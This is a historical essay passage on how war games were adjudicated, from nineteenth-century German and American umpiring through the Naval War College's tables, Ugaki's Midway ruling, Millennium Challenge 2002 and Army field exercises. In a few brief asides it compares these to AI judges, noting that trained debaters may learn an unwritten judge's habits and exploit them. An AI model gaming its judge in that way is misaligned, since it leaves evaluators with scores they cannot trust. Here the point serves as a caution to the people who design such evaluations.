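When the US Army took up the German game, it had very few of the officers Verdy's method relied on. Major W. R. Livermore, who published *American Kriegsspiel* in 1879, agreed that free umpiring had worked well in Germany, where many officers knew both war and war games. But the American army was small and scattered among remote garrisons, most of which had no such officers. Livermore therefore based his game on Naumann's and tried to make the calculations fast enough to keep up with a free game. To reduce record-keeping, players turned a unit's block to show one mark when it had lost two tenths of its fighting power and two marks when it had lost four tenths. A board with rows of holes served as a calculating table, a record of losses and a clock.

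The game was still slow. The second edition, in 1898, warned umpires that they "must not" make all the calculations in every case. Captain Farrand Sayre, who lectured at the Army Staff College, considered it the best game of its type, but said it took about as much work to learn as speaking a foreign language.

In his 1898 preface, Livermore also admits that he had tried to update his figures for new weapons but had no recent war to test them against. A postscript adds that the war with Spain had since settled several of the open questions. Without a war, a table goes out of date much as an officer's experience does, although readers can see when the table was last revised.

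Major C. W. Raymond of the Artillery School argued for rules in 1881. He had directed games himself, and he found that after a few of them a director is always following rules, whether he knows it or not. The choice, he wrote, was between rules that many people had studied and tested and "rules extemporized by a single authority", which change with every new director. So a director with discretion does not judge each case afresh, and players who meet him every month can learn his habits as they might learn a table. An AI judge with no written criteria can have such habits too, and trained debaters may find them before the developers do.

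An unwritten rule can take account of things that nobody has managed to put in a table, such as the morale of Meckel's platoons, so Raymond's argument doesn't settle the matter. Not all Americans who tried both methods sided with him. Captain Eben Swift, who translated Verdy's book in 1897, had struggled with many systems and concluded that Verdy's was the only one American students could use. Sayre also chose free umpiring for the lectures he published in 1908 as *Map Maneuvers and Tactical Rides*. He observed that the Germans had found the strict game too great a strain on their patience, and that Americans had less patience than Germans. He conceded that few American officers had experience of high staff work in war, but reported that well-taught students at the Staff College ran large games well enough to make them "interesting and profitable". That is a lower standard than accuracy,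 but it may be the right one for a training exercise.

Sayre's book also contains direct evidence of how judgment suffers without experience. A Staff College pamphlet, reprinted as an appendix, noted that many officers had watched target practice and come away with exaggerated ideas of what firearms could do. Reisswitz's casualty figures had also been too high, perhaps for a similar reason. The college gave directors and umpires a table of fire effects and had them practise on made-up situations until they could estimate losses sensibly and knew which factors mattered. They put the table away during the game itself. This method keeps the speed of free umpiring and gives umpires a common starting point, but they all learn any error in the table.

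### Why small games kept their tables

McHugh writes that umpires in Germany kept using tables to some extent in games with companies and battalions, but switched to judgment or a mixture of the two in larger games.

The purpose of each game was part of the reason. Vego describes the "small war game" of the 1870s as a way to test the effect of fire, with four to six companies, one or two squadrons of cavalry and at most half a battery of guns. If the players are there to learn what rifle fire does, what they learn is only as accurate as the umpire's estimate of the losses. In a game about an army corps, they are there to practise moving, supplying and informing large bodies of troops. Meckel thought that the director's most important task in such a game was to give the players news of the enemy, mixing true, incomplete and false reports in the right proportions. He recommended experience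 in high staff posts for this task, and it is hard to imagine a table doing it.

Another reason to let officers rule by judgment was that throwing dice took too long in large games. Suppose that each platoon throws once in each of Meckel's two-and-a-half-minute rounds, and that each throw and its entry in the records take 30 seconds. Three platoons a side firing at each other for half an hour then need 72 throws, which take 36 minutes. Forty platoons a side fighting for six hours need 11,520 throws, which take four days and nights without a break. Sayre's solution for big games was to give players only the senior commands and let the director settle everything below them.

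The division was never strict. Verdy used no tables for his own example, though it was small, with two battalions, two squadrons and a battery on one side. McHugh mentions in passing that small games with tables also gave officers a feel for losses, which they could draw on later when umpiring a larger game on judgment alone.

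## The US Naval War College: a rulebook revised over decades

German umpires gave up their tables as their games grew larger, but the US Naval War College in Newport, Rhode Island, kept its own and by the 1920s was using them to decide battles between whole fleets. This was easier at sea because, as McHugh points out, a ship can't hide behind a ridge or change the area it takes up, as a company of infantry can. An umpire could measure most of what mattered in a gun battle, such as the range and the angle of the target.

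William McCarty Little, a retired naval lieutenant living in Newport, introduced war games to the college in six lectures in 1887. The games became part of the regular course in 1894. Little's rules for the first student games filled four pages. The visibility tables came from an earlier game, the ships' top speeds from past records, and the figures for their fighting strength from the judgment of experienced officers.

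Games often began on charts. When the fleets met, play moved to a gridded board or, after the First World War, to the floor of a large room, where screens hid ships that would have been out of sight at sea. By the 1930s one rulebook, the Naval War College's *Maneuver Rules* (1933), covered both kinds of play.

### Fifty minutes to sink a battleship

In about 1900, the rules gave a battleship a life of 1,000 points. A table listed how many points its full broadside took from an enemy in one move of two and a half minutes, such as 120 at 1,465 yards and 40 at 2,912 yards. The umpire read the points off a marked stick while measuring the range. The table was based on the assumption that a battleship firing at full strength at 2,500 yards would sink its equal in 20 moves, or 50 minutes, which is 50 points a move.

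The rules accounted for return fire by reducing a ship's firepower as it took damage. A ship that had lost 30 per cent of its life lost half its firepower, and one that had lost 60 per cent lost three quarters. If two equal battleships fought at 2,500 yards, each would lose 50 points of life a move for six moves, then 25 for twelve, then 12.5 for the last 32. The fight would take 50 moves, a little over two hours.

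By about 1916 the college was measuring a ship's life in hits from 12-inch guns, with 20 for a modern battleship. It was also using probabilities of hitting: the most accurate guns always hit at 1,000 yards, but only 17 times in 100 at 10,000. There was also an even chance that smoke would interfere with the shooting.

### A broadside without dice

In 1922 the college adopted the War College Fire Effect System, which was based on the guns and armour of actual ships. Its tables gave the percentage of a target's life that a single gun could be expected to destroy in a three-minute move. The figure depended on the range, the target's angle to the line of fire, and whether observers corrected the aim from the ship, a kite balloon or an aeroplane.

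The umpire multiplied this figure by the number of guns firing and by a factor called M, which was 1 in normal conditions. M fell by 0.1 for every 10 per cent of damage the firing ship had suffered above the waterline. It also fell if the ship had just opened fire or had switched targets, or if the sea was rough. It rose if nobody was shooting at the ship, or if twilight silhouetted the target.

Suppose an American battleship fires eight guns at a Japanese one, and the table gives 0.5 per cent damage per gun (an invented figure). The normal damage is 4 per cent. But the American ship has already lost 20 per cent of its strength above water, so M is 0.8 and the Japanese ship loses 3.2 per cent. If that damage is above the waterline, the Japanese ship's fire is 3.2 per cent weaker in the next move.

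Nobody throws dice. A college text from 1922, which McHugh quotes, explains that dice had been a mistake. In a few games, an unlikely result might turn up every time and teach students something false, and the course had no time to repeat each situation until luck evened out. With averages, "a given result will always follow". Reisswitz had wanted to avoid that predictability because it lets players calculate the best move. The college seems to have thought that a misleading throw was the greater danger, which is reasonable for a class that might try a tactic only once.

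The umpires had little latitude in gunnery. They could decide that the sea was rough, but they had far less freedom than Meckel's umpire, who could choose among five columns. The Royal Navy had moved towards relying on umpires' judgment, and by the First World War its umpires were estimating the gunnery in major games, according to slides from Connections UK, a war-gaming conference.

Jon Scott Logel, a historian at the college, says in the Hoover Institution's recorded webinar *Wargaming the Pacific* (2026) that at its slowest in the 1930s, the American method took 57 minutes to adjudicate three minutes of play.

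### Who changed the rules, and on what evidence

The college's Department of Operations compiled the rulebook, which had grown to 110 pages by 1923. The June 1933 edition replaced one from June 1932, so the department was probably revising the rules every year at that time. The department also tried out rules between editions, such as those in the college's *The Small Scale Game Board, Tentative Rules for Gun and Torpedo Fire* (December 1935).

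Two groups kept the system going. Most of the instructors were recent graduates on temporary duty, so they knew the current fleet. The civilians who plotted the games stayed for decades, which meant that someone always knew how the tables worked. McHugh, who joined them in 1934, recalled in an interview for the Naval War College (1983) that nobody left or got promoted.

The evidence on gunnery came from target practice and studies of how shells penetrate armour, and battles provided a check. In November 1916, less than six months after the British and German fleets fought at Jutland, a lieutenant named Holloway Frost drew up rules for replaying the battle from official and newspaper reports. The naval historian Norman Friedman says that both fleets had scored far fewer hits than theory predicted, and that this taught the college how much less effective weapons are in combat.

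New weapons needed new procedures. Torpedoes entered the single-ship game in 1897. For air attacks, the umpire counted the anti-aircraft guns in the aircraft's way, taking one destroyer's guns as a unit. He then adjusted the count with a multiplier that started at 1. A torpedo attack added 0.6, and gunfire on the ships at the same time subtracted 0.2, so ten units facing both counted as 14. The umpire then used a table to find how many aircraft the ships shot down before the aircraft could attack.

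These figures rested on less evidence than the gunnery tables and left more room for lobbying. StrategyPage's *Book Review* of a history of the navy's full-scale exercises describes supporters of aircraft and submarines arguing fiercely for higher hit probabilities and more damage. The review concerns exercises at sea, but the college had to settle the same numbers. Written rules spare an umpire arguments during a game, but people who care about the result can still argue over the rulebook beforehand.

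### The same error in every game

The president of the college was well placed to influence the figures used in its games. Admiral William Sims, who held the post after the First World War, used game results to argue that the United States had got a bad deal in the Washington Naval Treaty of 1922, which limited the size of the major fleets. Friedman says that Sims cheated by greatly overstating the power of British guns. With the right figures, the American fleet did better.

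A fairly small error can decide a battle under these rules. If two identical battleships, one British and one American, can each destroy 4 per cent of the other's life in the first move, and each ship's fire weakens in proportion to its damage, they sink together. If the entry for the British guns is a quarter too high, the British ship destroys 5 per cent instead. The American ship is then weaker after the first exchange, so it does less damage in the second, and the gap widens with every move. It sinks in the 33rd move, after about 100 minutes, while the British ship still has 43 per cent of its life.

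Without dice this happens every time. Dice would let the American ship win occasionally, but the average over many games would still be wrong. Playing more games doesn't correct the error either. In 1896 the college played 120 tactical games to find out what extra speed was worth to a battle fleet, and concluded that it was worth surprisingly little. If those games all used the same gunnery figures, they were not 120 independent tests. Only evidence from outside the games, such as a firing trial or a battle, could show that an entry was wrong. A rubric for scoring AI answers can repeat an error in the same way, and can also become outdated as the models learn.

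### Learning the tables

There is only slight evidence that students tailored their play to the tables. McHugh remembered players visiting the drafting room before a game to look at drawings of the previous year's, and he imagined that they then tried something different. He called these recollections hazy, and he didn't describe anyone winning through a flaw in the rules. According to StrategyPage, officers at sea often bent the rules creatively and sometimes broke them.

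McHugh also does not describe the staff closing a loophole that students had found. He did say that his colleagues tended not to tell him how to assess damage when he asked. But he was a junior plotter, and the staff would have had difficulty keeping the method from students, who had the rulebook and did some of the damage assessment themselves.

To some extent, the college wanted students to base their tactics on the tables. It designed the 1922 system to help them compare the strength of fleets and make sound tactical decisions. A student who saw that his shells would pierce the enemy's armour at a certain range, but the enemy's would not pierce his, was supposed to fight at that range. If the table was wrong, he learned a false lesson while using the system as intended, as Meckel had feared young officers would.

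### The rules and the Pacific war

Chester Nimitz, who commanded the US Pacific Fleet in the Second World War, told the college in 1960 that "nothing that happened during the war was a surprise" except the kamikazes, Japan's suicide pilots. Logel says Nimitz and the college settled the familiar wording in letters in 1962. The claim is too strong however he phrased it.

American intelligence didn't know about Japan's torpedoes, for example, so the rules couldn't include them. But Friedman says that the games regularly included night torpedo attacks. The students were therefore practising a realistic kind of battle with inaccurate figures. A student who had learned from the games how close he could safely bring his ships to a Japanese force at night would probably have brought them too close.

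The college also advised against putting torpedoes on American heavy cruisers, though many foreign ones carried them, because game statistics showed that most of the torpedoes were still on board when the cruisers sank. That result depended on how quickly the rules let a cruiser sink and how close they required it to come before firing torpedoes.

The treatment of aircraft held up better. Both sides had aircraft in the games, so officers who had never flown learned what planes could do. Friedman's main example is Raymond Spruance, a cruiser officer who went on to command carriers at Midway. The games also suggested that carriers were very vulnerable and should operate apart from the battleships. The hit probabilities were very uncertain, but that conclusion would have held even if they were off by a fair amount, which may be why it was useful in the war.

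The damage rules deliberately left out lucky hits. Friedman notes that the British battlecruiser *Hood*, which blew up in action in 1941, would not have done so in the games. Under the college's rules after the war, a ship that had lost 60 per cent of its effectiveness had a one-in-three chance of sinking, but a ship still couldn't blow up early in a fight.

Other gaps came from ignorance of the enemy. American intelligence could not find out how thick the deck armour on Japanese ships was, or how well Japanese shell fuses worked. An ordnance officer later complained in a bitter paper that the college was teaching students to fight using details it didn't know. Every box in a table needs a figure, and a guess looks the same as a measurement. The rules also included little about how Japanese officers would behave. According to Friedman, the Americans who played the Japanese side acted as Americans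 would.

### What the games changed

The best-documented effect of the games began when an officer questioned a victory. In the big game of 1933, the American fleet crossed the Pacific to relieve the Philippines and beat the Japanese fleet, as it usually did. Captain Van Auken, the college's evaluator, noticed that most of the American battleships had damage below the waterline. They would stay afloat only as long as their pumps kept running, and the southern Philippines had no docks where they could be repaired. The Japanese could go home for repairs and would then win the war.

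Van Auken's report, which also compared several earlier games of the same campaign, went to the Chief of Naval Operations, the navy's senior officer. The navy then replaced its plan for a direct advance on Manila with a step-by-step advance across the Pacific, which is broadly how it fought the war. The rules had helped because they recorded underwater damage separately and changed little enough from year to year that the games could be compared. But the Americans had won under those rules, and it took an experienced officer to see that they would lose.

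Historians differ on how much credit the games deserve. Friedman (2018), in *Winning a Future War*, considers their contribution to the wartime navy enormous and perhaps decisive, although the college lost influence after 1933. Lillard (2013), in *Playing War*, finds that the games were not particularly innovative. He thinks they mattered because the college played them for so long, which gave officers a shared experience. The change of plan in 1933 is good evidence for Friedman's view, since a specific report led to a specific decision. It is much harder to show that the games made anyone a better commander.

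In an essay for the Hoover Institution, Friedman compares the US college with Britain's naval college, where students in the 1930s heard one lecture on naval aviation and played one game, at the end of the course. The Royal Navy's wartime record with aircraft was generally less impressive than the US Navy's. But the two navies had different aircraft, budgets and enemies, so war games can explain only part of the difference, and nobody can say how much.

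## Midway 1942 and Millennium Challenge 2002: rulings set aside from above

After his navy won a game at Newport, Captain Van Auken warned that it would lose the war. In the spring of 1942, by contrast, a Japanese admiral directing a war game changed the umpire's ruling that two of his own fleet's carriers had been sunk. In Millennium Challenge 2002, an American command refloated most of a fleet that the opposing side had just destroyed. There is little evidence that nineteenth-century umpires gave way to rank. The evidence that superiors overrode umpires is better for these two games, although the Japanese case rests on very few witnesses.

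### Nine hits become three

Japanese naval planners wanted to capture Midway, an American island base in the central Pacific, and the western Aleutians in early June 1942. In July they would seize points in New Caledonia and Fiji, and in August raid Australia and move against Hawaii. They tested the whole sequence in a series of war games that spring. Rear Admiral Ugaki, who directed the games, was also chief of staff of the fleet that would carry out the plan.

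The disputed ruling, as McHugh describes it, came when land-based American aircraft attacked the Japanese carriers while the carriers' own planes were away bombing Midway. The umpire rolled dice, as the rules required, and ruled that the carriers had taken nine hits and that two of them, the *Akagi* and the *Kaga*, had sunk. Ugaki reduced the hits to three and the number of carriers sunk to one. When play moved on to New Caledonia and Fiji, he let the carrier he had counted as sunk take part.

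McHugh took the story from *Midway – the Battle That Doomed Japan*, by two former Japanese naval officers, Fuchida and Okumiya, and did not check it. Okumiya was the umpire who threw the dice, so he knew what had happened at the table, but Ugaki had overruled him, and he was writing after a defeat in which both carriers really had sunk. He and Fuchida wrote that Ugaki's arbitrary rulings always favoured Japan, and they blamed "thoughtless and stupid arrogance".

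Historians working from Japanese records have since rejected Fuchida's best-known claim about the battle, that the carriers were about five minutes from launching their own strike when the American dive-bombers arrived. The story of the dice may still be true, but relying on its details would be unwise.

*Battle of Midway*, from the US Navy's Naval History and Heritage Command, gives a different account. The officer playing the American side did what the real American commander later did, with very similar results. The umpire ruled his actions "impossible", and the Japanese side got its lost ships back. The Japanese losses are cancelled in both accounts, but here the umpire helped the Japanese side, while in Okumiya's he ruled against it and the director overruled him. The two accounts may describe different moments in the same series of games, or one may be a garbled form of the other.

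### Ugaki's defence

Returning the sunken carrier to the game is easy to defend. The officers had met to rehearse three months of operations, and they could not rehearse July properly without the ships they expected to have. McHugh allows a director to bring forces back if this serves the purpose of the game. Bringing the carrier back does no harm as long as everyone remembers that it sank in June. McHugh also makes the director responsible for having the results summarised and properly presented.

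Cutting the hits from nine to three is harder to defend, because it changed what the June game had found. Even so, Ugaki may have been right about the number. The nine hits came from dice in a single game, and the American naval college had given up dice to avoid such chance results. In the real battle, planes based on Midway attacked the carriers several times and hit none of them. The damage came from carrier-based dive-bombers. The U.S. Strategic Bombing Survey, an official study of the air war, lists three hits on the *Soryu*, two on the *Akagi* and four on the *Kaga*, which coincidentally also total nine.

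So three hits was a better forecast for the land-based bombers than nine. But the game had also raised the question of what would happen if American aircraft found the Japanese carriers while the carriers' planes were busy with Midway, and that question did not depend on the number of hits. In the battle, the *Soryu* was rearming planes to attack the American carriers instead of Midway when the bombs fell. A director who doubted the dice could have said why, had the umpire throw again, and made the fleet's officers answer the question anyway. McHugh mentions no explanation from Ugaki, and once the sunken carrier had returned as well, the players had no losses left to explain.

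Nobody can say whether keeping the result would have changed the plan. The Japanese commanders also did not know that American codebreakers had worked out the plan's outline and approximate date.

### Ten minutes in the Persian Gulf

Millennium Challenge 2002 tested new ideas about how American forces should fight. Congress ordered the exercise, and US Joint Forces Command ran it from 24 July to 15 August 2002. It cost $250 million and involved about 13,500 people, with simulated fighting run from 17 sites and live training at nine. The scenario was set in 2007. Blue, the American side, had a staff of 350 under Lieutenant General B. B. Bell. Red had a staff of 90 and played a rogue commander in a country resembling Iraq or Iran.

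U.S. Joint Forces Command's *Millennium Challenge 2002 Final Report* lists "rapid decisive operations" as the main idea under assessment, supported by two others. Effects-based operations meant combining military force with diplomatic, economic and other pressure. Operational net assessment meant pooling intelligence to predict how an enemy would react.

General Buck Kernan, who headed the command, chose Paul Van Riper, a retired Marine lieutenant general, to lead Red. Van Riper already distrusted the command's games. Zenko (2015), in *Millennium Challenge*, reports that in a game the year before, the controllers ruled that Blue had destroyed all 21 of Van Riper's buried missiles, although Blue never knew where they were. The command then told Congress that the game had supported its ideas. When Van Riper complained, he was promised that the next game would be honest and allow "free play".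 Shortly before that game began, Kernan said publicly that Red had "the ability to win here".

Blue opened with an ultimatum of eight demands, the last of which was surrender. The ultimatum expired on 27 July. Van Riper expected an attack after that and decided to strike first. He knew Blue could intercept his communications, so he sent his most sensitive orders by courier, and his airfields directed aircraft with flashing lights instead of radio. On 26 July about two thirds of the aircraft he planned to use flew a rehearsal over land, and he saw no reaction from Blue.

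Then Red fired missiles from the shore, from commercial ships and from low-flying aircraft, while speedboats loaded with explosives rammed the fleet. The attack overwhelmed Aegis, the radar system that tracks and intercepts incoming missiles. According to Zenko, within five or ten minutes Red sank 19 ships, including the carrier, several cruisers and five amphibious ships.

### How nineteen ships became four

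*Opposition Force Senior Mentor's Observations of Millennium Challenge 2002* (Van Riper, 2002) is the fullest account of what happened to this result. The National Security Archive (2024), a research organisation in Washington, published the text after the government declassified part of it.

Van Riper compares three assessments of the fleet's losses, from the computer simulation, a retired naval officer and the control group. The officer had 30 years' experience of surface ships and had commanded a unit that taught sailors to control damage and fight fires. The first two assessments showed heavy losses, including major warships and amphibious ships. The control group ruled that Red had destroyed four ships, none of them major warships or amphibious ships. It also put several ships that the officer had judged out of action back into play as fully operational.

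Accounts differ on why the ships were refloated. Van Riper writes that the control group had "re-engineered" the losses to leave Blue with the fewest ships it needed to continue. Zenko's interviews support him. Airborne troops and marines were waiting at bases across the United States to practise landing against opposition, and Kernan, who felt he "had to do the forcible entry piece", ordered the ships refloated. But Jones reports in *How the U.S. military lost a $250 million war game in minutes* that an adjudicator ruled the attack "wouldn't have happened" in a real war.

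If the ships came back to keep the live troops on schedule, Red's victory is still a finding about the fleet, but if they came back because the attack was unrealistic, Red hadn't won. The controllers could have settled which it was by logging their reason when they made the ruling.

Kernan gave reasons to doubt the attack in a briefing that September, recorded in the U.S. Department of Defense's *Gen. Kernan And Maj. Gen. Cash Discuss Millennium Challenge's Lessons Learned* (2002). The live ships had to stay in narrow training lanes near the coast, and the simulation moved the virtual fleet to match them, so ships that would normally have stayed over the horizon were suddenly within sight of the shore. The controllers had also switched off the simulated ships' self-defence systems because they kept shooting at commercial traffic. Both points are serious, and they suggest that 19 was too many.

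According to Van Riper, the naval expert learned that a flaw in the simulation prevented Blue's missiles from shooting down air-launched missiles. The expert removed every hit by an air-launched missile and recounted, which reduced the losses by one ship, the cruiser *Antietam*. This check covers only one type of weapon and doesn't answer Kernan's point about the fleet's position. But anyone can follow the correction, because the expert identified the fault, removed only the hits it could have affected, and kept the old count for comparison. Van Riper doesn't explain how the control group reached its figure of four.

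### Radars switched on to order

The control group's later rulings limited what Red could do next. From the start, Red could not begin major attacks between 9 p.m. and 9 a.m., because the controllers had too few staff at night. They rewrote the night rules on 28 and 29 July. Zenko writes that neither side could attack at night, but one of the messages Van Riper quotes allowed Blue, but not Red, to start fights on land.

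On 29 July the exercise director began sending instructions straight to Red's acting chief of staff, bypassing Van Riper. Blue had not destroyed enough of Red's defences for the landings to go ahead, and the transport aircraft for the live troops were available for only 36 hours. The controllers therefore told Red which missile batteries should turn on their radars and "absorb expected Blue strikes". If that failed, they would turn the batteries off. Zenko adds that the controllers forbade Red to fire on the aircraft carrying the troops.

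Van Riper gave up command six days into the event. In the U.S. Department of Defense's *DoD News Briefing 20/8* (2002), General Peter Pace, vice chairman of the Joint Chiefs of Staff, told reporters that Van Riper had not resigned, which was true only in the sense that he stayed as an adviser.

The controllers kept scripting events. On 5 August Blue's staff realized they could not gather enough troops to take four disputed islands, so the controllers had Red's forces surrender on two of them. Blue also wanted to target Red's commander himself. Red had entered his location in the simulation from 1 August, but Blue could not find him. From 5 August the controllers scripted his location every day, until a Blue raid killed him on 9 August as planned.

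Operational net assessment was supposed to help Blue find and understand its enemy, so Blue's failure to find that enemy was itself a result. The controllers replaced that result with a success, which is hard to describe as keeping the game going.

The refusal to let Red use chemical weapons is less clear. On 29 July Van Riper said he would use nerve gas if Blue invaded the mainland. The exercise director told him that this was out of character for the commander he was playing. Three days later Red's acting commander asked again, and the controllers replied that Blue's response would involve information too secret for the exercise. Pace told reporters that real troops were on the ground and that a simulated gas attack would have disrupted an expensive schedule. Kernan also cited the schedule, which left no time to wait for the gas to clear.

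All four explanations may be true, but only the first is a judgment about what the enemy would do. If gas was out of character for the enemy, we can still learn something from Blue's success without facing it. But if there was no time for gas, the threat was just as real and the event had not tested Blue against it.

### The command's explanation

Pace and Kernan argued that critics had confused an experiment with an exercise. Pace said that an exercise sets two minds against each other, while researchers running an experiment change one thing at a time and so sometimes have to stop a player from doing something that would spoil the data. Kernan thought Van Riper had judged the event as an exercise and did not know about many of its constraints, because he had not wanted any information beyond what Red needed. Kernan also said he regretted using the words "free play".

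This justifies some of the limits. Whichever side was winning, the command could learn whether a general could plan an assault from an aircraft in flight, linked to more than 400 planners and commanders. But it could not learn whether Blue's ideas would defeat an enemy who was free to hide his missile batteries, because the enemy in the exercise had to reveal his.

Van Riper made a similar distinction, grading almost every complaint by how much it would affect the assessment of the command's ideas. He thought the changes to the night rules mattered little, but losing an independent Red commander mattered a great deal. He concluded that the result had been "preordained from at least 31 July" and that the command could present the event only as training.

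At the September briefing, Kernan said that two of the command's four main ideas, effects-based operations and operational net assessment, were not ready to go forward. Major General Dean Cash, who directed the command's experiments, could see both sides during play and knew that Red's attack was coming. He said that operational net assessment was supposed to let Blue's staff "see all, know all", and that it had obviously failed. Bell, whose fleet Red had sunk, said that everyone had learned from the disaster. He later had at least 20 red teams set up to look for weaknesses in plans by thinking like the enemy.

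The people involved remembered the defeat and learned from it, but the official record was less clear. In the opening summary of the final report, the command called the event its "most extensive and realistic assessment of our concepts to date". Jones notes that the command described the loss of the carrier group as only "moderately unsuccessful". Later in the 752-page report, in a passage that Zenko quotes, the command acknowledged that its controllers had constrained Red until "the end state was scripted", which "ensured a blue team operational victory". In August, Pace had said he believed the game was not rigged, and in September Kernan had denied that the command had decided anything in advance. The passage Zenko quotes supports Van Riper's main point, but the command did not release the report for years, and someone who read only the summary would not have learned that the outcome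 was scripted.

### Why hidden changes spoil the honest results

An invented example shows the harm a hidden change does. Suppose a navy thinks its plan is equally likely to be good or bad. A good plan wins 80 games out of 100, and a bad one wins 30. If the director reports results honestly, a win raises the chance that the plan is good from 50 per cent to about 73 per cent, because 80 of every 110 wins come from good plans.

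If the director secretly turns half of the losses into wins, a good plan appears to win 90 games out of 100 and a bad one 65. A reported win then raises the chance that the plan is good only to about 58 per cent. If the director reverses every loss, the chance stays at 50 per cent and the navy learns nothing from the game. Readers can't tell which wins the director changed, so they have to discount all of them.

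Neither rules nor judgment prevents a ruling from being set aside from above. The Japanese umpire had rules and dice. Joint Forces Command had 42 linked simulations, and an experienced officer assessed the naval losses separately. In each case, an authority with an interest in the result changed the ruling afterwards. Ugaki's fleet was about to carry out the plan. Kernan's command developed the ideas being tested, ran the test and wrote the official report. An AI company is in a similar position if it trains the debaters, chooses the judge and reports how well the judge did. If it reruns a debate because the verdict looks wrong, outsiders can't interpret its figures unless it also keeps the first verdict.

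Changing a ruling does much less damage if the controllers record both the original and the new ruling, who made the change, and why. Players can continue with the new ruling while analysts use the old one. If someone always finds reasons to favour the same side, readers can at least see the pattern. With such a record, Ugaki could still have brought back his carrier and Kernan could still have refloated his fleet.

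The closest thing to such a record for Millennium Challenge is Van Riper's own report. He gave six copies to senior officers at the command and, according to Zenko, never received a response.

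## US Army field exercises: from umpires' opinions to recorded hits

Most of the ships Van Riper sank existed only in a computer. In a field exercise, almost everything is real except the ammunition, so an army can try to measure who would have hit whom. The US Army began doing this in the 1970s. Before that, its umpires counted weapons, compared the totals and estimated the losses.

### Flags and fire power in 1941

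In September 1941 two American armies fought a mock campaign in Louisiana, the largest field exercise the country had ever held. More exercises followed in the Carolinas in November. The umpires took their instructions from the U.S. Army's *Umpire Manual* (1941), which General Headquarters had issued that February.

Headquarters saw a battle as the sum of many small fights, so it placed most umpires with companies and battalions. When opposing units came close, the umpires on both sides raised white flags and everyone halted. The umpires then met and decided whether either side was strong enough to advance. If one was, they put red flags along its front and blue flags along the front of the weaker side, which had to withdraw. If the umpires disagreed, the majority decided, and a tie went against the stronger force.

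Umpires measured strength by adding up weapons. A rifle counted as 1, an automatic rifle as 3 and a heavy machine gun as 10. In one of the manual's training problems, a squad has 12 rifles and 2 automatic rifles, which makes 18 points at 500 yards. Shells falling close by halve the total to 9. At 800 yards both kinds of rifle count half as much, so the squad's total falls to 4.5.

Under the Army's semi-rigid adjudication, an attacker needed at least twice the defender's fire power to advance, and usually three or four times as much. Headquarters insisted on this because umpires tended to favour the attacker. It also warned umpires that they usually assessed far too many casualties, so it set a normal rate of 2 per cent an hour, or four men in a company of 200, for a fight between equals. An umpire could double the rate for a company that moved in a bad formation.

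The system ignored much of what soldiers did. Umpires assumed that every weapon in action was fully effective, so a squad that aimed carefully scored the same as one that fired at the sky. When an umpire recorded losses, nobody left the company. If artillery fired at machine guns that an observer could see, an umpire drove to the map position the observer had given and planted a flag at the nearest machine guns, even if the position was wrong. An observer who misread the map therefore got the same result as one who read it correctly.

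### How a rule beat the tanks

The rules for tanks caused the sharpest dispute. When tanks charged anti-tank guns, the umpire ruled out three tanks for each gun that had opened fire at 500 yards or more, two at 300 yards and one at 150. The tanks could destroy a gun only by overrunning it. Headquarters accepted that tank fire would destroy some guns in a real battle, but it expected the losses to be small, and umpires had no practical way of working them out.

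Suppose 12 tanks charge four anti-tank guns, which open fire at 500 yards. Under the rules, the umpire removes all 12 tanks and no guns. In battle, the tanks could have stopped at a distance and shelled the guns, but the rules gave that no effect. The first version of the manual also counted the .50-calibre machine gun as an effective anti-tank weapon. Headquarters later narrowed the machine-gun rule and let mortars, artillery and foot soldiers silence anti-tank guns, but tanks still had to drive up to a gun to destroy it.

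These rules suited the views of General Lesley McNair, the chief of staff at General Headquarters, who had signed the manual. McNair thought it wasteful to fight tanks with other tanks, which cost $35,000 each, when a much cheaper gun could do the job. In one six-day exercise in the Carolinas, two armoured divisions lost 844 tanks, 82 more than their full strength, because tanks that umpires had ruled out came back into play at midnight. Jacob Devers, the head of the Armored Force, complained, "We were licked by a set of umpire rules."

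Devers was partly right, but observers also blamed the armoured divisions for attacking piecemeal and with too little infantry. The total of 844 doesn't show how much of the defeat was due to the rules and how much to bad tactics. It would have helped to recount the losses under a different rule, as the naval expert did for one type of missile in Millennium Challenge.

The Armored Force, which lost, seems to have learned more than the anti-tank forces, which won. It added infantry to its divisions, while the anti-tank forces saw little reason to re-examine their methods. On 27 November 1941 the War Department ordered 53 battalions of "tank destroyers", units meant to hunt tanks with guns. Planners had proposed 220 such battalions in August, before the manoeuvres, but McNair used the results to argue for the programme. After the battalions had fought in Tunisia, the army's ground command demanded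 a new version of their manual. The historian Gabel, in *Seek Strike Destroy*, calls their doctrine "fundamentally flawed". General Bruce, who ran their training centre, mostly blamed "a misinterpretation of words".

### Reading the enemy's number

The War Department's *Umpire Manual* (1944) revised the army's instructions but still had umpires use control flags. In the early 1970s, trainers still decided casualties largely by opinion. Gray (1983), in *Engagement*, gives the example of a sniper who opens fire on an 11-man squad. The trainer has to decide how many men the sniper hits and whether the sniper escapes, but the squad is spread over a large area and the trainer can't see where each man is in relation to the sniper. Soldiers found such rulings unconvincing or unfair, and they could always argue that they had died only because the trainer said so.

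Gray worked at the Army Research Institute, which studies how soldiers learn and behave. In 1973 the institute demonstrated a replacement called SCOPES, short for Squad Combat Operations Exercise (Simulation). Shriver, Mathers and colleagues (1975), in *REALTRAIN*, explain how it worked. Every soldier wore a three-inch-high, two-digit number on his helmet and had a six-power telescope on his rifle. To shoot an opponent, he read the man's number through the telescope, fired a blank and reported the number to the controller, a trainer who accompanied his side. The controller radioed it to a colleague on the other side, who took the man out of the exercise. This took five to ten seconds.

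To score a kill, the sniper or a squad member had to read his target's number, which was legible at up to 250 metres. A machine gunner fired blanks while his assistant read numbers through binoculars.

The institute then extended the idea to tanks and anti-tank weapons and called the whole system REALTRAIN. In a tank, the controller looked through a telescope mounted in the breech of the main gun. He ruled a hit if the gun was centred on the target when the shell would have arrived. For the light anti-tank weapon, a tube fired from the shoulder, the controller checked the soldier's aim through a pair of clear plates marked for different ranges.

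Artillery and mines still depended on controllers' judgment. When a unit called for artillery, a soldier waited for a realistic delay and set off a small charge at the map position the unit had requested. A controller then decided who was close enough to count as killed. But unlike in 1941, an observer who misread the map missed his target.

Reading the number on a man's helmet took good eyesight and a steady hand, as shooting him would, but the soldier didn't have to allow for wind. A man whose helmet was hidden was safe even if the rest of him was in plain view. So Gray's claim that soldiers knew real bullets would have hit them is too strong. But the test was the same for everyone and took most of the decision away from the trainer. AI developers do something similar with verifiable rewards, where a program checks the answer instead of a judge rating it.

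### Experts who explain the result

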